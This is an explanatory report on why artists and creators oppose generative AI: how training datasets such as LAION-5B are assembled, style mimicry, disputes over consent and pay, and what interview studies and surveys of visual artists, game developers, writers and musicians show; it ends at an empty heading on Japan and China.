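# Opposition to generative AI among artists and the public, and how it leads creators to withhold work and protect their trades

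## What artists are reacting to

Generative AI is software that produces new images, text, music or video after training on large collections of existing work. Image generators reached the general public in 2022, and since then many illustrators, writers, musicians and other creators have opposed the technology. Some object to how developers collect the work used for training. Others object to losing commissions, to bosses who press them to use the tools, or to sellers who pass off machine output as hand-made. Their responses include lawsuits, union contracts, bans and publishing less of their work.

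### How developers build a generator

Image generators are trained on pictures paired with text that describes them. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described the largest public collection of such pairs at the time, 5.85 billion of them. They began with Common Crawl, an archive that has scraped (automatically copied) public web pages in bulk since 2008. They searched the archived pages for images with alt-text, the short description a page provides for blind readers and search engines, then downloaded the images and removed tiny and redundant ones. CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers, scored how well each caption fitted its picture. The team dropped every English pair with a similarity below 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Filtering reduced about 50 billion candidate pairs to the final 5.85 billion.

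No step in this process recorded who made each picture. The released files give each image's web address, caption, size and match score, plus estimates of whether it is pornographic or watermarked. They have no field for an author or a licence.

Developers then use the pairs to train a diffusion model. The training program adds random visual noise to a picture and has the model predict the noise, with the caption as a clue. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the prediction's error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. To make a new picture, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

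To build a text generator, developers collect web pages, books and articles, which need no captions, and train a model to predict the next fragment of a word from everything before it. The model writes by predicting one fragment after another.

Training produces a very large set of numbers rather than a folder of pictures, which is partly why developers speak of learning while many artists speak of theft. In *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI*, Salvaggio (2023) accepted that no single artist makes a difference in such a large training dataset, but added that the models could not exist without the thousands of people who had shared their work online.

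LAION-5B also shows how research data came to be used commercially. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that people use the dataset only for academic research. When their paper appeared in October 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on subsets of the data, was already public under a licence that allowed commercial use. Stability AI, the company behind the generator, had also helped to fund the dataset. Developers now tend to publish far less about their sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers them in one sentence, which lists publicly available information from the internet, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. An illustrator cannot tell from this whether her work was included.

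### Why a prompt can return a living artist's manner

Image captions on the web often include the artist's name. A model trained on many pictures labelled with one name learns to associate that name with the pictures' palette, subjects and brushwork, much as it associates "cat" with whiskers. *Style mimicry* is the use of a model to produce new work in a particular living artist's manner. The best-known early target was Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator. *Glaze* (2023), which introduced a tool that protects artwork from such copying, traced the mimicry to the many pictures of his that are labelled with his name in the training data.

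Prompting a model with an artist's name works poorly when little of the artist's work is online. A mimic can instead use fine-tuning, which means briefly training a finished model further on one person's pictures. As few as 20 pictures can be enough. In the first widely known case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and released it for anyone to use.

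In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of 10,000 prompts that people had typed into Midjourney, a popular commercial image generator. About a quarter named artists, with 14.7% naming one and 10.8% naming several. Some of these artists, such as Alphonse Mucha, are long dead, so the share naming a living artist must be smaller. The researchers also found that a name has less effect in a long, detailed prompt, and almost none in two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. They suspected that the developers of those models had filtered the training data. Users may still be able to get an artist's style from them by describing it.

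Companies have added their own limits, with patchy results. In March 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. But The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* noted that the company still allowed the styles of whole studios, including the Japanese animation house Ghibli.

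In October 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab found that ChatGPT was putting real cartoonists' signatures on fake New Yorker cartoons. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quoted Nieman Lab's count of more than 15 cartoonists. Strangers asked one of them, Brendan Loper, whether he had drawn a viral cartoon of Dolly Parton entering heaven, which he had not. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026), OpenAI declined to explain how its models might have picked up the signatures. The most likely explanation is that the training data included signed cartoons, and the models learned signatures as a recurring pattern in such pictures.

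### Why nobody asks or pays the maker

Part of the reason is practical. A program that collects billions of links has no contact details for the people behind them, and nobody has a reliable way to measure what one drawing added to a model. Equal shares would also be tiny. If Stability AI had divided the entire $101 million it raised in October 2022 among the 2.32 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B, each picture would have earned about four cents. This arithmetic does not apply to Rutkowski or Mengert, however, because people used their names or pictures deliberately and one at a time.

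Copyright protects particular works and generally leaves style free for anyone to imitate. Developers in the United States argue that training is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, and courts are still considering that argument. European Union law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. This is an *opt-out* system, in which developers may train on a work unless its maker objects. Under an *opt-in* system, they may train on it only if the maker agrees. Salvaggio objects that opt-out puts the burden on people who may never have heard of generative AI, let alone of their right to refuse.

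When developers do pay, they tend to pay whoever controls a large archive. Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. A spokesperson for the magazine told Nieman Lab that it had never let a developer train on its cartoons, and that its standard freelance contracts do not allow such licensing.

### How the conflict began in 2022

The tools spread quickly. In March 2022, OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). In July, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney both moved to open beta, which let the public try them (Schultz, *A.I.-Generated Art*, 2022). Stable Diffusion followed on 22 August (TokenizedHQ, *Are you looking for a timeline of all Stable Diffusion release dates*). It mattered more to artists than the others because anyone could download it for free,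 run it at home, switch off its filter and fine-tune it.

OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list in September 2022. Tech Brew's *A breakout year for AI art brings as many questions as answers* (2022) reports that five weeks later more than 3 million people were using the tool to make over 4 million images a day. In early October NovelAI, a subscription service for machine-written fiction, added a generator for anime-style pictures. This made the issue personal for many anime illustrators, because NovelAI's developers had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Danbooru, an image board where fans repost illustrators' work with detailed tags.

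Rutkowski did not blame the people who typed his name, but he told an interviewer that the practice was "starting to look like a threat to our careers", as quoted by the art site My Modern Met. Tom Mason, Stability AI's chief technology officer, responded that there were open questions and differing legal opinions, which he expected to be resolved over time.

In November 2022, DeviantArt angered many of its members by launching its own image generator. In December, users of ArtStation, the largest art portfolio site, protested by covering its front page with a crossed-out "AI" logo, as PC Gamer reported in *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*. In January 2023, a group of artists filed the first lawsuit of its kind against image-generator companies.

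### Opposition, displacement and holding back

People often conflate several things when they discuss resistance to generative AI. *Opposition* is an attitude of disapproval towards some aspect of the technology, whether or not the person acts on it.

*Displacement* is the loss of paid work, income or audience because buyers or viewers turn to AI output. An illustrator whose client switches to Midjourney has been displaced, even if she likes Midjourney. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reported on a survey by the Association of Illustrators, and its headline finding measures displacement rather than opinion.

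*Withholding* means choosing not to publish finished work, or removing it, so that others or their machines cannot use it. An illustrator who deletes a portfolio for this reason is withholding, as were some ArtStation users who closed their accounts. An artist who posts less because nobody looks at the pictures any more is affected by *crowding out* and is not protesting.

*Knowledge hoarding* means withholding techniques, processes or teaching that a person once shared freely. For example, an illustrator might keep posting finished pictures but stop publishing tutorials. The term is disapproving, though the behaviour can be reasonable. Withholding tutorials mostly hurts other people who wanted to learn, whereas each picture an artist keeps back leaves an image model with one fewer example.

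*Protectionism* covers rules and collective action that shield human creators from AI competition. A convention that bans AI prints from its sales tables is protectionist in this sense, even if the ban has other aims. Protectionism requires an organisation, a union or a government, whereas individuals can withhold or hoard work on their own, for example by deleting an account.

### Four things people oppose

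"Against AI art" can mean at least four positions, and plenty of people hold one without the others.

One complaint is that developers train models on artists' work without consent, and it applies even if nobody ever sells a generated picture. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study with queer artists, one participant compared this training to "tracing", the fan-art offence of copying another artist's drawing without permission or credit. A model trained on data used with consent seemed more ethical to that participant. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study of Chinese painters, cites an earlier interview study that summarised the demands of 20 creative professionals as consent, credit and compensation.

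Even artists who consent to the use of their work for training may object to how others use the tools. Another artist in the queer artists' study thought consent would make the tools much more ethical, but still worried that people would use them to make images demeaning to others. A generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could also take an illustrator's clients just as easily as one trained on scraped pictures.

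Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* and found that 85% never used generative AI in their work. Some had tried it and given it up because the results were poor. One dropped Midjourney on learning that its makers had sourced art without permission. Others refused image tools but accepted text tools for side jobs such as marketing keywords or meeting transcripts. Some used AI only because an employer pushed them.

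Artists also complain that selling AI output as human work is deceptive. It misleads buyers, and it harms honest artists, who now have to answer suspicions that they used AI. One artist surveyed by Jiang and colleagues records the making of most pieces as proof. A person could be comfortable with generators and still want every generated picture labelled.

Survey answers suggest that some artists see AI as both a threat to art workers and a good thing for art. In data from about 250 artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 60.6% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, and 46.0% agreed that AI art models are a positive development in the field, so at least 16 people must have agreed with both. 81.0% wanted developers to disclose their training data. Jiang and colleagues asked a blunter question and found that 99% of respondents disliked generative AI. However, they recruited largely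 through their own social networks and warned that a survey billed as being about workplace effects may over-represent people with strong negative views.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews record people's reasons in their own words but cannot show how common those reasons are. Surveys can measure that, though only for people like those who answered, and angry people may be more likely to answer (an example of selection bias). Experiments can establish cause. If researchers show the same picture to two random groups and label it as AI-made for only one of them, any difference in the ratings comes from the label, at least in that artificial setting. Market data such as job adverts, freelance contracts and sales can reveal losses that nobody complained about, but researchers need a comparison with similar work unaffected by AI to distinguish AI's effect from an ordinary slump.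 They often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected one. Platform studies count posts and deletions but are weak evidence of motive, since an artist who quits in protest and one who quits for lack of viewers look the same in the data. Case records, meaning court filings, contracts and published rules, are good evidence of what organised groups demanded and won but contain little about freelancers who belong to no group. Economic models work out what creators would do under stated assumptions about their incentives, so they are most useful for effects that have not happened yet, such as how AI training would be affected if enough artists stopped publishing.

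## Interviews: the reasons artists give

Between March and May 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States about generative AI. They published the results in April 2026 as *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. They recruited the artists through Reddit and Twitter, spoke to each for about an hour and gave each a $25 gift card. The artists made many kinds of work, including fan fiction, cartoons, pottery, crochet, noise music and video games. Only one, a game developer, lived mainly from art, while five others occasionally sold pieces, for example at fan conventions.

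The recruitment notice invited both positive and negative attitudes, but nine of the 15 people who answered disliked generative AI, six of them strongly. Four were neutral and two liked it. Eight had never used it, six used it rarely, and one, who worked in musical theatre, used it sometimes. After seeing this pattern, the researchers chose to focus on where the scepticism came from.

The artists differed in what they refused to do. An illustrator had chosen never to use the tools because developers had built them from other people's work without consent. A fan fiction writer felt guilty for once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept, which seemed to her almost a betrayal of the writers and artists she valued. A maker of pottery, garments and prints had stopped posting work online and showed it only in person. A science-fiction writer would never let AI write her stories but had used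 it to look things up and edit pitch letters.

By contrast, nearly all the creative professionals in a study by Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported benefits from using AI. Of the 125 participants, 97% said it saved them time and 68% said it improved their work. Anthropic recruited them through crowdwork platforms and had an AI system interview each one for 10 to 15 minutes. The company has an obvious interest in such findings, and some academics also dislike the method. In Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, the researcher Cotter complained that the company seemed to misunderstand what qualitative research offers.

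Neither group was a random sample, and much of the difference between them probably comes from who signed up. Interviews like these do show how a person's reasons fit together and, if researchers return to the same people, how those reasons change. In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 professionals and six hobbyists, every year from 2021 to 2025. Four missed some of the later rounds, so the figures for 2025 cover 14 people.

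### Consent, credit and pay

The queer artists described training on scraped art as "stealing", "theft" and an "invasion of privacy". The potter worried that Microsoft might be taking pictures from a Tumblr blog they had forgotten about since 2013. An opt-out would not have reassured them, because they could not check whether a company respected it.

In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) examined the demands for consent, credit and compensation separately. They interviewed 20 people who earned money from creative work: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. Almost all wanted developers to ask permission in plain language before training on their work, and to give them time to decide. The exceptions were employees who reasoned that their company owned whatever they made at work. Some employees also doubted that they could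 refuse an employer. One programmer accepted training because the tools were still weak, but would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job prospects, a condition that a single signed contract would not capture.

The 20 interviewees disagreed about credit. Some wanted recognition, while a freelance writer thought it mattered only to famous authors. A product designer feared that a far-right group might generate images with a model trained on his work, and he did not want his name attached to them. All of them wanted compensation, though many employees considered their salary sufficient until they left the company.

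Gero and colleagues also interviewed writers about training data. According to the summary in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the writers were more concerned about imbalances of power than about the technology itself. This fits the potter's distrust of opt-outs and the programmers' doubts about saying no to an employer.

Researchers at Sony AI, whose parent group also owns a major record label, think a single yes-or-no decision about training is too crude. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a hobbyist painter and a signed musician may want different terms. They proposed checking the rights holder's conditions each time a user requests an output, with refusal as the default. An artist could then allow classroom use but forbid advertising. However, somebody would still have to make developers run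 the check, and the potter's objection was that artists cannot see whether they do.

The photographer Charlie Engman defended AI art in a 2024 essay called "You Don't Hate AI, You Hate Capitalism". In a passage quoted on timboucher.ca, he objected that critics treat human creativity as a sudden rupture instead of a "cumulative, collaborative process". On this view, it is odd to condemn AI for being derivative, because all art builds on earlier art.

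This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that artists invent from nothing, but the fan artists do not think that. The participant who compared scraping to tracing was happy for people to draw over a "base", a template that its maker posts for others to use, because the maker had given permission. HOLO's *Photographer Argues That "You Don't Hate AI, You Hate Capitalism"* (2024) notes that Engman counts artists whose work becomes training data among the people AI companies exploit, alongside content moderators in the Global South. He mostly disagrees with the critics about what to blame. One of the queer artists took a similar view, and wished that artists would campaign for workers' rights rather than argue over whether anyone should use AI at all.

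### Competition from the tools

One of the Chinese painters complained in 2022 that AI was "stealing my future opportunities" by borrowing from her drawings. She objected that the tool had taken her work and might now take her clients.

By 2024 she was using AI for backgrounds and found it extremely convenient. In 2025 she said she could produce three or four concept drawings a day, at a company where one a week had once counted as fast. Her pay had barely changed, and clients asked for more options and more rounds of revision because she was quick. A game artist in the same study had felt safe in 2022 because he thought AI could not manage the mood and narrative consistency his studio depended on. By 2025 he had left the company, and he reported that people still in the industry were being offered half of the roughly 7,000 yuan he used to earn. Of the 14 painters whom Meng and colleagues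 interviewed that year, five described shrinking pay, fewer openings or unemployment.

A cartoonist among the queer artists thought that employers were replacing people because they wrongly believed AI could do the work. If so, artists can lose their jobs even if critics are right that AI output is poor, because the decision depends on the manager's opinion of it. None of the 30 visual artists Johnston and Thue (2024) interviewed for *Understanding Visual Artists’ Values and Attitudes towards Collaboration, Technology, and AI* mentioned losing work personally, although some feared it. Interviews may miss such losses, because an illustrator rarely hears about a commission that a client decided not to offer.

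Some artists do not expect AI to compete with them. One artist in *ORIBA* (2025), a study of a chatbot that role-plays artists' invented characters, was not worried about losing his job because he considered his work too complex for AI. The Chinese game artist said much the same in 2022.

Creators who use AI willingly tend to say it makes them faster. A web writer told Anthropic's interviewer that daily output had gone from 2,000 polished words to well over 5,000, and a photographer had cut turnaround from 12 weeks to about three. But several of these users also confirmed the critics' fears. A creative director who no longer hired a $2,000-a-day product photographer admitted that "my gain is another creative's loss". Another artist worried about having to sell generated work to keep up. Their accounts are useful because they had reason to play the problem down, and they show why an artist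 may use the tools and still resent them.

### Style and signature

Professional artists depend on buyers recognizing whose style they are looking at. In 2022 a hobbyist in the Chinese study asked what her signature meant if viewers could no longer tell the difference, since her name used to guarantee originality. Hutiri and colleagues add that a signature style, which copyright generally does not protect, may take years to develop.

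Engman's reply about cumulative creativity is stronger here than it was on consent, because artists do learn by imitating each other and few would want the law to forbid it. He also thinks the art market's reverence for originality is bogus (Bainbridge, 2025, *‘It surprised me’: artist finds inspiration in what AI art gets wrong*). The artist Sarp Kerem Yavuz argues in *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (2026) that artists have long made good work with troubling tools. Richard Mosse photographed Congolese rebels on infrared film that the US military had developed to detect camouflage, and Jon Rafman built a series out of Google Street View screenshots.

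Neither example is much like style mimicry, because Mosse and Rafman repurposed the equipment of an army and a technology company and did not offer buyers a cheaper version of another artist's pictures. But Yavuz's comparison does show that a tool's bad origins need not spoil every work made with it.

By 2025 the Chinese hobbyist had settled on drawing every sketch by hand, letting AI lay down the base colours (the stage where she always got stuck), then correcting the mistakes and finishing the details herself. She said this was the only way to feel that the drawing was still hers. Another painter in the study let AI suggest backgrounds and layouts but never let it touch a character's face, where she felt the personality lay.

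### Poor or generic output

Complaints about quality have changed most over the years. In 2022 the Chinese painters said AI pictures were garbage, were collages and had no soul. By 2023 one of the painters was saving AI-generated comic characters on her phone as colour references, and another admitted that many AI pictures were hard to tell from human work. In 2025, six of the 14 complained instead that the pictures were monotonous, and one found them unsettling because they were too perfect.

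In October 2026 the children's illustrator Rob Biddulph similarly complained, in TechRadar's *I don't think this is a fight that artists can afford to…*, of a "sort of soullessness" in the AI posters he kept seeing in shops and cafes. The site summed up his objection as a lack of personality rather than of quality.

Engman answers that many critics have barely tried the tools. He told Bainbridge that they have seen other people's pictures or played around for a couple of afternoons without getting anything exciting. He values the tools' mistakes, and his book *Cursed* is full of distorted images, many of them based on his mother. Eight of the 15 queer artists had never used generative AI, but the illustrator who refused over consent would presumably still refuse after getting exciting results from Midjourney.

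Several of the queer artists shared Engman's taste for errors. One loved the "pretty freaky" early images, in which you could watch a machine struggle to make sense of things, and thought them more like art than the polished pictures that came later. Better models may please clients but disappoint these artists, who liked AI as a strange, separate medium and resent it when it imitates their own.

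Readers do not always share the low opinion of AI's quality. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI writing with work by people from graduate creative writing programmes, and readers preferred the AI writing. An artist who opposes AI mainly because its output is bad will therefore have a weaker case each year. One of the Chinese painters said as early as 2022 that quality was not the real problem, and her objection would apply equally to a flawless picture. When she draws a forest, she draws on a place she has been, with its own light and air, whereas a model calculates what forests statistically look like.

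### Meaning and relations between people

In 1989 Keith Haring left most of *Unfinished Painting* empty to represent how AIDS was cutting lives short, including his own. In late 2023 somebody posted a version in which AI had filled in the empty space, and many people were appalled.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers begin with this episode because their participants cared deeply about who makes a work and for whom. A man who crochets presents for his friends saw giving them as a queer act in a country that does not teach men to show such affection. The potter gives friends pieces to remind them they are loved. The fan fiction writer realized through fan communities that she was queer, and has since contributed to charity magazines. These artists thought AI offers the product without the relationship. One feared that judging art only by the result would make people less empathetic and easier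 to exploit.

They can hold this view without being hostile to machines. The fan fiction writer, who also embroiders, saw hand and machine embroidery as two ways to approach a piece of art, partly because people who use machines do not pretend to have done the work by hand. Similarly, the musicians in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025) strongly opposed AI as a collaborator but were eager to use a prototype that left them in charge of the creative process.

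Yavuz's letter answers a similar objection from Pope Leo, who had written that algorithms lack the spark of humanity and that human art differs in its very nature from what machines produce. Yavuz replies that artists have always used tools, beginning with the brush, and that the user decides how much control to keep. He argues that a person can take careless photographs on autofocus and can also use AI with intention and craft. That is surely possible, but interviews with willing users suggest that they easily lose control. All 125 creative professionals Anthropic interviewed wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when AI made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas, and a musician hated to admit that the plugin had most of the control.

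### Harm to beginners

Some artists fear for people still learning. A writer interviewed by Kyi and colleagues already found publishing "horrifically difficult to get into" and worried about what would happen when AI could write a convincing novel. A design student in the Chinese study had spent years practising composition, colour and line. By 2025 a tool could do these things in fifteen seconds, and he no longer knew what he had to offer.

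Beginners also have mixed feelings. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), novices found unfamiliar tools intimidating but were excited to use them. Some thought that people selling AI art undercut artists' income, and one wanted AI pictures labeled so as not to copy from them by accident. A student who studies anatomy from references needs the hands in them to be accurate.

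Defenders of AI can reply that software may teach artists. In *Artly* (2026), researchers gave digital artists a tool that commented on their drawings and pointed them to lessons by human teachers, but made no pictures. Many participants said it was the first time they had experienced AI as a support rather than a possible threat. Such a tool would suit one artist Johnston and Thue interviewed, who was self-taught and described getting stuck with nobody more experienced to ask.

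Hostility to AI may also hurt beginners. The novices in *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) said that their community saw AI-assisted work as lazy and cheap. Most experimented in private and did not show their peers the results, so they seldom got useful criticism. One added that clients usually paid less for AI-assisted work.

### What would remain if every artist were paid

If developers paid every artist whose work they used and nobody lost income to AI, the complaints about missing compensation and lost commissions would go away, as would much of the worry about careers for beginners. One of the queer artists thought the whole fear of replacement came from the need to profit from art, and that people would not be having the argument if artists did not have to make a living from their work.

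But other objections do not depend on money. Participants in the study by Kyi and colleagues were more willing to let AI train on work they did for an employer than on their own side projects. One product designer hardly cared about the designs he made at work for users and the business, but would be angry if a company profited from the personal projects he cared about. If these participants had only wanted payment, they should have guarded their commercial work most closely, but they were more protective of their personal work.

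Hobbyists are the clearest test of whether opposition depends on income, because they have no art income to lose. The potter, whom the Carnegie Mellon researchers do not list among the artists who sell work, strongly dislikes generative AI and has withdrawn from the internet over it. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, quotes a writer with a very small audience that already rejects AI. This writer said the only practical effect of the scraping was anger that the work "was stolen".

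Fan fiction writers, who generally write for nothing, also object to AI. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes one member of the community who finds it "so insulting and violating". According to *FicSim* (2025), fan writers were dismayed to learn that Common Crawl contained some of their stories, and lawyers for Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, asked the US Copyright Office for a right to opt out of AI training. The FicSim researchers wanted fan stories for a dataset that tests how well software judges similarity between long texts. They wrote to each author individually, explained the project and promised not to train models on the stories. Enough authors agreed to create the dataset, which suggests that for at least some of them the lack of permission mattered more than the computational use of their work.

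Some hobbyists still object to AI because they worry about other people's income. The illustrator who refused to use AI was mainly concerned about working artists, writers and actors. Several of the queer artists accepted private use and objected only when somebody profited or took a job away. These people might well drop most of their opposition if everyone were paid, but the potter would not.

Not all artists who earn nothing from their art oppose AI. Hobbyists in the Chinese study were freer than professionals to refuse it, but at least one chose to use it in her drawings. A stained-glass artist told Johnston and Thue that if AI did something unwelcome, there was no need to use it. The artist added that a machine could not take over a stained-glass window and turn it into something unrecognisable, as it could a digital picture or a piece of writing.

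## Surveys of artists: how many oppose, and what they oppose

Published figures on artists' views of generative AI vary widely. Among the visual artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues, 99% disliked it. In June 2026 Adobe reported that 86% of creatives called AI positive for their work. Most of the gap comes from who answered, who asked them and what the question was, so interpreting each figure requires knowing how the researchers found their respondents.

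### Visual artists

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 92% strongly disliked generative AI. Few used the tools at work, but 45% came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and only 6% never did. About 80% believed they were competing with generative AI. While 90% thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn, 54% thought it had reduced their income.

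The researchers recruited 35 artists through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from a screening form that required evidence such as a portfolio. Contacts of the first author, who is a professional illustrator as well as a researcher, shared the form on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. The checks kept out impostors, but a form shared this way mostly reaches people similar to those who share it. Respondents were not paid, so those who completed the survey probably had something they wanted to say.

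The sample was also unusual in that two-thirds identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* cites research in which transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans viewed AI much more negatively than members of dominant social groups. But this cannot explain the result, because only four or five people in the whole sample did not dislike generative AI. Even if all of them were among the 124 who did not identify as LGBTQ+, about 96% of that group still disliked it.

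An older survey drew on a wider range of people and got less uniform answers. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers collected from 459 artists between March and September 2023. About half came through social media, emails to artists' groups and flyers at the University of Vermont, and the survey company Qualtrics supplied the rest from a panel. Of the artists, 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45% agreed that they are a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both. Only nine were illustrators, and the answers are now three years old, so they are a poor guide to what illustrators think today.

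*When Algorithms Meet Artists* looks more closely at the same survey, using the responses of 252 participants, all practising artists in the United States. Fewer than half held a simple view, with 60 seeing AI purely as a threat and 44 purely as a good thing. Another 55 agreed that it was both. Artists who had used AI art models were nearly three times as likely to hold both views (29.7% against 10.9%). The researchers suggest that experience with the tools makes people's opinions more nuanced, but artists with mixed feelings may also be more willing to try them.

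### Game developers

The Game Developers Conference, an annual trade event in San Francisco, surveyed more than 2,300 people across the video game industry for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), published in January. The survey also covered topics such as layoffs and game engines, so people were less likely to take part because of strong feelings about AI than in a survey about AI alone. Even so, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, 30% a mixed one and 7% a positive one. Among visual and technical artists, 64% thought the impact was negative.

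Journalists and campaigners often quote the rise in negative responses, from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The organisers print the three figures side by side, but warn that changes to the 2026 survey make yearly comparisons difficult and that reliable ones will have to wait until 2027.

At least one of the changes probably lowered measured opposition, because the organisers made more effort to include investors, marketers and support staff, and people on the business side tend to view AI more favourably than artists do. The share calling the impact mixed also fell from 51% to 30% in a year, which is consistent with ambivalent people turning against the technology. Opposition among game workers has probably grown, but it is uncertain by how much.

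Many people in the game industry use tools they disapprove of. Of those surveyed, 36% used generative AI in their jobs, about five times the share who thought it was good for games. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Most users kept it out of the finished product, with 81% using it for research or brainstorming and 19% for generating game assets.

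### Companies that sell to creators

Adobe sells Photoshop and the image generator Firefly, so it has an interest in showing that creative people like AI. For its June 2026 study, it surveyed nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. It excluded anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI.

Adobe published two versions of *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), and the 86% figure refers to a different group in each. In the web version, it applies to creatives overall, 38% of whom use AI daily. In the longer version, it applies to only one of four groups, a "pragmatic middle" that makes up 41% of the sample. The other groups are two kinds of enthusiast (25% and 24%) and "deliberate skeptics" (10%). Among the skeptics, 56% said AI had been negative for their work.

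Weighting the four groups by size gives an overall figure between 81% and 86%, if nearly everyone in the most enthusiastic group was positive. The headline figure is therefore at the top of the possible range but not badly wrong. The same calculation for daily use gives only 30%. The headline 38% is much closer to the rates Adobe gives for American professionals, so the web page's headline numbers may describe only the Americans.

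Adobe has published other results favorable to AI. In March, Adobe and the research firm Advanis surveyed more than 400 creative professionals, and nearly nine in ten said generative AI had made their work better (Adobe, *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content*, 2026). In August, Adobe (2026) announced that 96% of creators in India said creative AI had accelerated the growth of their business or audience. But that survey covered only creators who were already using it, so it left out artists who had tried a tool, found it useless and given up.

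Uppbeat, which supplies music and other material to people who make videos, surveyed its users in February and March 2026. It received 1,792 replies, from weekend hobbyists to in-house brand teams (Beeson, *The Uppbeat Creator Report 2026*, 2026). Of those who replied, 37% said AI had made them feel more positive about making content and 35.5% said it had made them feel more negative (Orange Leader, *Uppbeat Publishes Creator Report 2026*, 2026).

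Uppbeat users' approval depended heavily on what the AI would be doing. Hypebot's *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (2026) reports that almost 60% were happy to have AI assistance in their workflow, 20.2% accepted AI generating music, sounds or other assets, and 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable. Selective quotation from this survey could therefore suggest either that creators welcome AI or that they detest it. The survey may also miss creators who have switched to generating their own music, since Uppbeat's users still get theirs from a library.

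### Arts graduates, writers and musicians

In late 2025 the Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, a nonprofit based at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed over 2,000 arts and design graduates from more than 100 American colleges. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) reports that 90% expressed scepticism about AI output, including environmental, copyright and privacy concerns. Yet 52% already used AI professionally, according to Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* The sample is one of the more useful ones because it was drawn from graduates rather than from a social circle or customer list, though it leaves out self-taught artists.

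Writers are similarly divided. In Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession* (2025), a survey of writing professionals, 61% used AI tools, and a quarter used them daily. Even among fiction authors, one in five were daily users, but those who did not use AI were "emphatically and uniformly angry about it".

British novelists were pessimistic about their own trade but not hostile to AI in general. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 80% of those surveyed agreed that AI benefits parts of society, and a third used it when writing, mostly for tasks such as looking up information. But half expected AI to replace their work entirely. Respondents thought romance authors were most at risk, followed by thriller and crime writers.

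PRS, which collects royalties for British songwriters and composers, surveyed its members and received more than 2,600 replies. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that 76% thought AI could harm their livelihoods, 7% more than in a similar PRS survey in 2023. The question was about potential harm, so members who had lost nothing so far could also agree.

Trade bodies have interests too. *Brave New World?*, a joint report published in January 2026 by five British organisations representing musicians, authors, performers, illustrators and photographers, aimed to change government policy. The Independent quotes it as calling for creators to organise and demand justice, and The Stage (2026) describes it as a compilation of arts organisations' data. Members who feel wronged are the most likely to fill in a union's questionnaire about AI. Their answers may still be true, but the percentages deserve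 the same caution as Adobe's.

Gallup describes a study less exposed to this problem because it used Gallup's workforce panel and federal labour market data. The study found little evidence so far that generative AI has broadly reduced artists' earnings, whereas 54% of Jiang's respondents thought it had reduced theirs. The two groups differ, though, because an occupational category for artists includes many people who would not be in an illustrators' Discord server.

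### Japan and China

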